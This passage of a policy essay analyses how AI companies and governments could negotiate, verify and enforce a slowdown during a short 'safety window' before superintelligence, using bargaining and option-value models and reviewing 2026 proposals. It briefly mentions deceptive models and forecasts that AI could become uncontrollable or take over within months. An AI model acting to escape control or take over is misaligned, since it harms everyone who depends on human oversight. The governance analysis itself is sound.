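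A pledge is a promise by one party. If only one of these companies pledged to move 30% of its computing power, nobody would owe it anything in return, and breaking the pledge would damage only its reputation. A plan is weaker still, because it only describes what a company intends to do, and the company can change it at any time. The leading companies have only plans for using AI labor on safety, and as Cotra told 80,000 Hours, those plans leave out how much AI labor they would use.

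If an agreement has no trigger, the parties will have to argue during the window about whether it is time to act. If the agreed action is vague, such as "appropriate measures," they will have to negotiate what it means. A good trigger shortens the decision, but somebody still has to notice that it has occurred, and the long uncertainty over Anthropic's acceleration threshold suggests that this can take months.

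### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people find it easier to agree on rules when they can't tell whom the rules will favor. Economists later called this condition a "veil of uncertainty."

Suppose two companies are considering a slowdown that would make both of them safer, which is worth 6 to each. The company that is ahead would lose 10 by giving up its lead, and the company behind would gain another 4 because it could keep up more easily. Overall, the leader loses 4 and the follower gains 10, so once everyone knows who is ahead, the leader refuses. If the companies bargain earlier, when each has an even chance of leading, each gains 3 on average, and both should sign.

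The two sides will sign only if neither puts its own chance of leading above 71%. If both are overconfident and put their chance at 75%, both will refuse.

The agreement must also hold once it becomes clear who is ahead. The leader could then gain 4 by breaking it, so the penalty has to be more than 4. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violation, the penalty has to be more than 8. Better verification therefore allows a smaller penalty.

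A late deal is still possible in principle, because the follower gains more than the leader loses. The follower could pay the leader 7 to slow down, and both would be better off. But a company would find it hard to justify paying a rival billions of dollars to work more slowly, and such a payment could easily violate antitrust law.

Anthropic doesn't fit this example well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Amodei may think the danger justifies slowing down even for the leader, or he might expect a slowdown to protect Anthropic's lead. The terms of a proposal offer some evidence of the motive, since a company that mainly wants to protect its position should prefer limits that fall hardest on its rivals. Amodei has since proposed a mandatory wait after training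 each record-breaking model, which would usually fall hardest on the leader.

### Why early bargaining can be harder

While the danger seems distant, officials have more urgent things to do, and voters are unlikely to reward them for an agreement that may not take effect for years. The parties also don't know what terms to write. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied parties who can't describe every future situation in a contract and can't rule out renegotiating it later. Each party invests too little in the relationship, because the other may capture part of the benefit in renegotiation.

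An AI company might spend $300 million on monitoring equipment that is useful only under one agreement. Its rivals could then demand better terms, knowing that the money would be wasted if they walked away. A company that expects this will put off buying the equipment. Governments could avoid the problem by paying for the equipment, or the companies could choose equipment that would work under many agreements.

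A long future can also make people bargain harder, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will have to live with those terms for longer.

Suppose a company can hold out for two months to gain $100 million a month for the rest of the window, but the delay costs it $1 billion in extra risk. In a three-year window it gains $3.4 billion over the remaining 34 months, so holding out pays. In a six-month window it gains only $400 million, so it should settle. Negotiations may therefore go faster in a short window, though people would still need time to meet, read the text and get approval.

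One way around these difficulties is to write the agreement early and sign it when people are worried enough. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives three American examples of laws that followed a crisis and drew on earlier proposals. The 2008 bank rescue passed within days and grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal from months before. Within weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, old surveillance proposals became the core of the PATRIOT Act. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

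These three cases are all successes, and nobody has counted the drafts that went unused during a crisis. The cyberattack law took about fifteen months to pass after the hack became public, so even a prepared draft might not become law within a twelve-month window. According to gabsherm, the proposals in all three cases came through relationships inside government. An outside group with an excellent draft may be unknown to anyone with the power to use it.

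### Four months to negotiate and five to verify

Suppose negotiating a slowdown takes four months and building a system to verify it takes another five. The table shows how many months of the window a verified agreement would cover if the parties start as soon as the window opens and any agreement prepared in advance takes effect immediately.

| What people have prepared | Delay before it takes effect | 6-month window | 12-month window | 36-month window |
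|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| Only the agreed text | 5 months | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Only the verification system | 4 months | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| The whole agreement | None | 6 | 12 | 36 |

With no preparation, the parties would sign four months into a six-month window, which would close before anyone could check whether they were complying. In a three-year window, they would still have a verified agreement for three quarters of it.

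In the shortest window, preparing only the text provides one month of coverage and preparing only the verification system provides two, but preparing both provides six. In the longer windows, preparing the text saves four months and preparing the verification system saves five, whether or not the other is also prepared.

If people can prepare only one of them, the verification system is the better choice here. It takes a month longer to build, and inspectors who can measure how a company uses its computers will be useful under almost any agreement, while a finished text may contain the wrong terms. The parties could also build the system while they negotiate, which would cut the delay from nine months to five, but the engineers would then have to guess what they will need to measure.

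The response lag reduces coverage further. Suppose people take three months to notice the window and decide to negotiate, but only one month to recognize that a prepared agreement has been triggered. A verification system alone would then provide no coverage in a six-month window, five months in a twelve-month window and 29 months in a three-year window. The whole agreement would provide five, 11 and 35 months.

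Late agreements may be more useful than they look when measured in calendar months. If there were no response lag in the earlier example, where the research speed-up grows from 2 to 20 over a year, an agreement that took four months to arrive would cover 87% of the research, and one that took nine months would still cover about half. This assumes that people can still control AI well enough in the last three months for an agreement to matter.

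### What people have proposed so far

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. It cited arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, found the proposal short on specifics, and the company didn't answer questions about how it would work. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that there was no chance of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. Three months later, Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, as Karpf notes. But that response doesn't commit Musk to slowing down, so Giansiracusa could still be right.

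In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They were asking for the ability to slow down, which people can support without agreeing on when to use it.

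John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. That could make bargaining easier, because a researcher who privately favors a slowdown may assume that nobody at rival companies does, and a public list of names would show otherwise. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

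In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. He compared these evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two require others to agree.

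On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pace development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes the last principle as blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

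Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The time between those two milestones would therefore grow by very roughly 1.5 to 3 months. That would be a big improvement if the window were otherwise three months long, but a small one if it were three years. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

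A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by only about two and four weeks, and in Lifland's model the six-week training delay has a median effect of two or three days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even if six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland is more positive, partly because the company would get practice. A company that has already run a 14-day wait will know which teams can't work without the newest model, and could start a 90-day wait with less confusion.

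Governments have been less specific. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

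Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact." According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its guardrails would ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check the developers, and AI serves the public good. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

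Burnham will host the G20 summit in November 2027, as Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. If a twelve-month window opened when he announced the plan, it would close around the summit. The four months of negotiation in the example above may therefore be optimistic for an agreement among governments.

| Proposal | Trigger | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
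| Anthropic's June call | Loosely, AI that builds its own successors | Required, but not designed | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | None yet; asks for tools | None |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | None needed; access is continuous | Yes | None |
| Amodei's wider coordination | Still to be agreed | Evaluators at companies; harder between countries | Still to be agreed |
| White House accord | None | Outside auditors | None |
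| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | No dedicated check | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | Audits and embedded evaluators | The government can block a model |
| Manchester Compact | None so far | Independent experts | None so far |

Only the proposed law has all three, and Congress hasn't passed it. Verification is further along than the rest, because Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The world is therefore somewhere between having prepared nothing and having prepared only the verification system.

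The proposed law would also leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability should add to regulation, not replace it. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes because there may be no court left to award damages.

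### When the agreement names the wrong trigger

People who write a trigger years in advance may choose a test that every model soon passes, pick a danger that turns out not to matter, or set the threshold at the wrong level. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October 2026 set its trigger at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise it. Critics caught the problem while it was still easy to fix, but in a six-month window they might still have been arguing about it when the window closed.

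Using several triggers helps if they can fail separately. With the 18-month half-life used earlier, a trigger has a 40% chance of still working after two years. With three independent triggers, there is a 78% chance that at least one still works. But the same change in AI might make all three useless, and each extra trigger adds false alarms.

Regular reviews are a better remedy. If the parties update the trigger every six months, it will have at least a 79% chance of working whenever the window opens. Barbara Koremenos studied a slower version in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Governments that were unsure how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would work out limited it to 25 years at first, then extended it indefinitely in 1995.

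An AI agreement that expired every six months would be risky. If renewal took four months to negotiate, the parties would have to start after only two, and each could threaten to let the agreement lapse. It would be safer to keep the old terms in force until the parties agree on new ones.

AI companies can also agree on a procedure and leave the outcome open. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list without each country ratifying the change. AI companies could likewise agree that a panel of five will see certain data and vote within ten days on whether to order a slowdown of up to three months. If the panel misses its deadline, the slowdown could start automatically. The companies would have to settle who sits on the panel, which may be the hardest part, but they wouldn't have to predict which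 capability will be dangerous.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. This would avoid some of the difficulty, because inspectors can probably count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. But better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips, so a fixed cap would also need regular review.

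### When a competitor defects

A company that keeps an agreement while a rival secretly breaks it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. A fine is enough to deter the rival if the rival expects inspectors to catch it and expects to have to pay. Both conditions are harder to meet in a short window. If inspectors need three months to establish a violation, a company could cheat throughout a two-month window, and the money might not matter by the time the violation is established.

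Penalties for short windows should therefore take effect quickly. One option is a deposit like the $5 billion one in the earlier example, which can be collected without winning a lawsuit. Another is to let the other companies resume development as soon as inspectors find a violation. The violator then loses most of its advantage, but all the companies are racing again, so this rule is more useful for deterring violations than for responding to them.

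Companies can also make smaller promises that are worth keeping even if others cheat. Anthropic's promises about evaluators and a 14-day wait don't depend on what other companies do. Neither would be nearly enough to stop a race, but they let rivals see what one company is doing before deciding whether to join in.

Competition with China limits how long American companies can agree to wait. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That lead would allow a few waits of 60 to 90 days, but not a slowdown of several years. Lifland thinks many years are necessary to make the risk very small, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

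His plan needs time for negotiation, which a pause would provide if China didn't use the pause to catch up. Negotiating and verifying an agreement from scratch takes nine months, which would be too long with a six-month lead. If the verification system already existed, four months might be enough.

### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under it on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

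Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and going ahead without one as evidence of intent. They are seeking triple damages. Even if they lose, other companies may conclude it is safer to say nothing about slowing down, which would make early bargaining harder.

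The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

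Whether a safety agreement between AI companies raises antitrust concerns probably depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models doesn't obviously reduce competition, but agreeing to release better products later does, whatever the reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

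A law requiring every company to wait would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also meet Karpf's objection that the industry shouldn't set its own pace. Without such a law, companies can act separately, as Anthropic has with its waiting period. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit like the one in September.

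All of these take time, and a company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a legally doubtful agreement in a week because someone says the window has opened. Getting legal clearance in advance is therefore lag-cutting preparation. It is essential if the window lasts a few months and still useful if it lasts a year, but in a three-year window, companies could probably get clearance after the window opened.

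### When companies rewrite their own rules

Companies can also revise promises they made alone. When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the current version, Anthropic promises a delay only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

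These changes are understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But they make the original promises much less useful to anyone who was relying on them. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans. Each company writes its own plan, so it can weaken the plan without breaking its commitment.

A company could make its promises harder to change by putting them into a contract or a law, or by requiring the consent of someone with no stake in its success. It could also promise to give notice before weakening them. A six-month notice period would keep the promises in force throughout a window shorter than six months, unless the company had given notice before the window opened. In a three-year window, the same notice period would protect only the first six months, so the company would need a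 longer notice period or an outside party who could refuse the change.

The missile treaty behind Anthropic's June comparison had a similar clause, which required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left that August, but it accused Russia of violating the treaty and suspended its own obligations at once, so the notice period didn't keep the limits in force. An AI agreement would need a rule for these accusations, such as keeping the limits in force until inspectors have ruled on the complaint.

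## Keeping options open when the window length is unknown

A withdrawal clause gives a government the right to leave a treaty without obliging it to. Economists call such a right an option, and its option value is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. People who don't know how long the safety window will last can create similar options. They can make a small investment now to ensure they can still build something later, instead of either building it now or just putting it off.

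### Land, forests and factories

The theory began with decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, which is generally a reason to restrict it. Anthony Fisher set out the simplest version of the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and choose again in the next period. Nobody can undo the development. By the next period, the planner will know whether the land is worth more developed or preserved, but that knowledge is useful only if the land is still there to preserve. The option value is

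E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where D and P are the future values of the land if developed and if preserved, and E is the average over everything that might happen. A planner who learns before choosing gets the first term, and one who has to choose on the basis of averages gets the second. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows more can always make the same choice anyway.

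Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the argument to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In the model that Fisher takes from them, a firm is deciding whether to build a widget factory, an investment it cannot reverse. Next year the price of widgets will permanently rise or fall. Even if the firm expects a profit on average, it may do better to wait, because it can then skip the factory if the price falls. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that the rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs leaves out the value of waiting, which can be large.

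Waiting has this kind of value only if three conditions hold:

- The spending can't be recovered if it turns out to be a mistake.
- Useful information will arrive.
- The opportunity will still be there afterward.

Fisher points out that postponing a decision helps only if the person deciding will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. A widget maker can usually count on having a market next year, but someone preparing for the safety window can't count on having time to act, so the ability to act later is the most doubtful condition.

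### A tool that costs 4 and may be worth 10

Suppose a funder is considering a safety tool that costs $4 million. The tool will be worth $10 million if developers still use today's AI architecture when the window opens, and nothing if they have switched. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that today's architecture will persist.

Building now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. Waiting until the window opens is worth 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6, because the funder will then see which architecture developers are using and build only if the tool will work. The difference of 1.6 comes from avoiding a 0.4 chance of wasting 4.

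But if the funder waits, it gets 3.6 only if the window leaves enough time to build. If q is the chance of that, waiting is worth 3.6q, so the funder should build now if q is below about 0.56. The funder only needs to know how likely the window is to last long enough for this particular tool, not how long it will last.

Changing the conditions moves the break-even point. If the funder could resell a useless tool for 2, building now would be worth 2.8, and waiting would be better only if q were above 0.78. If the funder would learn nothing by waiting, waiting would be worth 2q and could never beat building now. If AI cut the cost of building the tool in the window from 4 to 1, waiting would be worth 5.4q and would be better if q were above 0.37.

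Information can be valuable to someone who waits even when waiting is a mistake. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value that learning adds if someone waits from the net value of waiting. If q is 0.4, waiting is worth 1.44 with the information and 0.8 without it, so learning adds 0.64. Waiting is still worth 0.56 less than building now. Anyone who argues for flexibility by citing only the 0.64 leaves out the value the funder gives up by not building now.

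The example also favors waiting by assuming that a tool finished late is as valuable as one that is ready from the start. If finishing late reduced the tool's value from 10 to 7, waiting would be worth at most 1.8. The funder should then build now, even if it were certain to have enough time later.

### Paying to make waiting safer

Suppose q is 0.4, and the funder can pay 0.5 now for a detailed design and a standing contract with engineers. If these raise q to 0.8, paying for them and waiting is worth 0.8 × 3.6 − 0.5 = 2.38, compared with 2 for building now and 1.44 for waiting without them.

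Guesses like the ones in the next table could produce those values of q. Without the design and contract, the tool is ready eight months after the window opens, including a three-month response lag. With them, it is ready after five months. Each value in the table is an average over the two possible architectures.

| Window length | Chance | Build now | Wait | Buy the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
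| 2 months | 20% | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 6 months | 40% | 2 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 25% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 36 months | 15% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.44 | 2.38 |

As the common claim says, a funder who knew the window would last two months should build now, and one who knew it would last a year or more should wait. The option is the best choice only for the six-month window, but it has the highest average because it does nearly as well as waiting in the long windows and much better in the six-month one. It is the worst choice in the two-month window, because the funder pays for a design that nobody has time to use.

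If the design and contract raised q only to 0.6, buying them would be worth 1.66, and the funder would do better to build the tool now. At a price of 0.5, they would have to raise q to about 0.7 to be a better choice than building now.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies adopting AI. A company can deploy a system now, wait, or run a pilot to learn how the technology works in its own organization before making the larger decision. Waiting also leaves that decision open, but it doesn't make the company any better able to act on it. The pilot is worth paying for only if it changes what the company can do when it makes the larger decision. By the same standard, a contract with engineers who would have been available anyway is worth nothing to the funder, even if it seems to add flexibility.

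### Reserves and drafts

A standing contract for computing power is the closest counterpart to a financial option, since the holder can let it lapse. Trained reserve staff are less reliable, because their skills fade and their employers may not release them in an emergency. Draft legislation costs little to write and keep up to date, but only a legislature can put it into effect.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose a strategy of this kind in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. They argue that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. In the example, a government that starts this work when a one-year window opens has a q close to zero.

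One proposal is for agencies to hire more experts than their present work requires. Another is a "reserve corps" of people in private companies whom the government could call on in an emergency. A third is for governments to collect information from AI developers now, so that officials already know how to handle it when it becomes urgent. Better computer security also preserves options, because a government can't do much to restrict a model that a foreign power has already stolen.

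Winter and Bullock also show how bad drafting can make a policy option obsolete. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency with the power to define which models were covered could have updated it much faster.

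Some decisions close off options and are hard to undo. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't have reversed the ban soon or replaced the state laws with federal ones.

Winter and Bullock's argument about cost is less convincing. They think governments should spend almost without limit on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to very powerful AI would justify the money. The same reasoning would support nearly any proposal that might help, and a government with few experts couldn't use it to choose between proposals. In the example, raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth 1.44 before costs, while raising it to 0.45 is worth only 0.18. A government should compare measures by how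 much each improves its chance of acting in time.

Winter and Bullock accept that some options are too dangerous to create. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use those powers against political enemies or companies it dislikes, even though quick executive action could be essential in a catastrophe.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The funder in the example learns about the architecture without doing anything, but some information comes only from acting. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn about the consequences of development over time whether or not they developed the land, as Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value*. *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (Charlier 1997) considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information.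 It finds that the advantage of waiting can then disappear.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves quickly but may prove harmful. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back. People learn about the risk as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once it seems safe. If the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption, at least after an initial period.

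This kind of learning may be so slow that people gain little reassurance by waiting through a short safety window. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the odds of a disaster are multiplied by e^(−λt) after t years without one, where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were coming. Suppose people initially put the chance of disaster at 50%, and λ is 0.1, so that a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average. A year without a disaster lowers the chance only to 47.5%, and two months without one lower it to 49.6%.

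*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only when people use AI. People then learn nothing by waiting, and rapid adoption can be best if they can reverse it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 3 in each, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it shows people whether AI is harmful. If they continue only when it isn't, the second period adds 0.54 on average, and the total of 0.34 is better than not adopting. If they can't stop, the chance that AI is harmful adds an expected loss of 0.72 in the second period, and the total falls to −0.38.

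AI safety researchers worry most about catastrophes that nobody could reverse, so learning from the harm after it happens is no use. But a safety organization often has to learn by taking reversible actions. It can wait to see which architecture developers use, but it can only find out whether its staff can run a monitoring system by having them run one. It should therefore pay for a small trial even if it has good reason to postpone the full system.

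### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows whether the chance of today's architecture persisting is 0.6 or 0.3, but in the example the best choice is the same either way. With the other numbers unchanged, buying the option is the best of the three choices for any chance between about 0.21 and 0.67. A funder that buys the option but never builds the tool loses at most 0.5, compared with 4 if it builds now and the architecture changes.

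The result is more sensitive to q, which the funder may be just as unsure about. The funder could look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever the probabilities are. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) do this in *Robust Technology Regulation* for a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn about a technology's dangers, or how quickly. They cite research on forecasts of extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100.

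The rule that does best in the worst case charges developers a fixed fee and lets them work freely up to a hard limit. Below the limit, developers can respond to any bad news they receive. The limit is needed because each month without an accident can make a developer just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. If the regulator is also learning, it should move the limit as its beliefs change. This requires enough expertise to form beliefs worth acting on, which a government has to start building early.

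Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers uncertainty about how productive safety research is. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI so long that a rival catches up, which Gan assumes would take about a year. In the main scenario, development can last at most 30 months, and safety research must make the final AI model about 57 times less dangerous. This reduction would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

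One policy that can work is for the company to do only safety research at first, then follow its normal development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can keep its usual pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. One version of this policy keeps both promises if productivity is high enough, and even at the lowest such productivity it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But the company never makes up the lost time. Its customers get nothing in the first two years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of its services. The delay is also acceptable only if the rival actually needs a year to catch up. The figures are illustrations rather than predictions because they rest on one forecasting group's judgments.

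### Rivals and unused options

Rivals can also make a company unwilling to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies option theory to a race to build artificial general intelligence. Uncertainty normally encourages firms to delay, but the paper finds that the cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect when they deploy if they all bear it equally. Suppose deployment carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every company 100, and whoever deploys first gains 5. A company that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces an expected loss of 10 whether it goes first or second, so going first leaves it 5 better off. Companies in that position won't keep society's options open unless a law or an agreement changes what they gain by going first.

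Less dramatic competition can also reduce an option's value. If every safety organization has a contract with the same supplier and they all call on it in the same week, some will get nothing. Suppose the funder in the example has only a 50% chance of having its contract honored, and otherwise falls back on its original q of 0.4. Its overall q is then 0.6, and the option is worth 1.66, which is less than the value of building now.

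An option is also worthless if nobody uses it when it is needed. The holder has to notice that the time has come and decide to act, whereas a tool that already exists needs fewer decisions. In the example, buying the option beats building now only if the funder is more than 87% likely to use it when it should. An organization whose leaders have never made a large decision quickly should be reluctant to assume it is that likely to act.

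The opposite failure is to go ahead when the option should lapse. Once an organization has paid for a design and hired engineers, it may struggle to tell them that the architecture has changed and their work is over. If the funder always builds when it has time, regardless of what it has learned, the option is worth only 1.1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argued that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, limited losses and a meaningful decision still to make.

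People can also use options theory to present inaction as a strategy. *The Value of Waiting*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), uses the theory to argue against passing AI laws quickly, since problems may become clearer with time. Winter and Bullock agree that early rules can be badly aimed, but they want governments to spend heavily on people and information in the meantime. The theory supports delay without such spending only if a government could still write and enforce a law after the problems become clear, and it probably couldn't do that in a window of a few months.

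Anyone who recommends flexibility should therefore be able to say what they are waiting to learn, when they expect to learn it, who will then decide, and what they have already paid for so that the decision can take effect. An organization that can't answer any of these questions is just waiting, which is the worst of the three choices in the example, at 1.44.

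## Dividing effort when the window length is unknown

Even an organization that knows what it is waiting to learn has to spend this year's money before it finds out. The best way to divide that money depends on how long the window might last, and estimates range from a few months to well over three years.

### How long forecasters expect it to last

Cotra's default in October 2025 was about twelve months from automated AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence. Two months later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole programming staff, to superintelligence would take less than a year. He gave a 60% chance that it would take less than three years, which leaves a 40% chance of it taking longer. Superintelligence here means AI that, at nearly every mental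 task, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips. A company with vast amounts of AI labor could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

The newest estimates are shorter. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027. In November 2026, they put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

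Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If the window opened in July 2026, when Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's research threshold, almost five months have already passed, and a takeover on Christiano's schedule would make the window 10 to 16 months long. Mowshowitz is less sure, and puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

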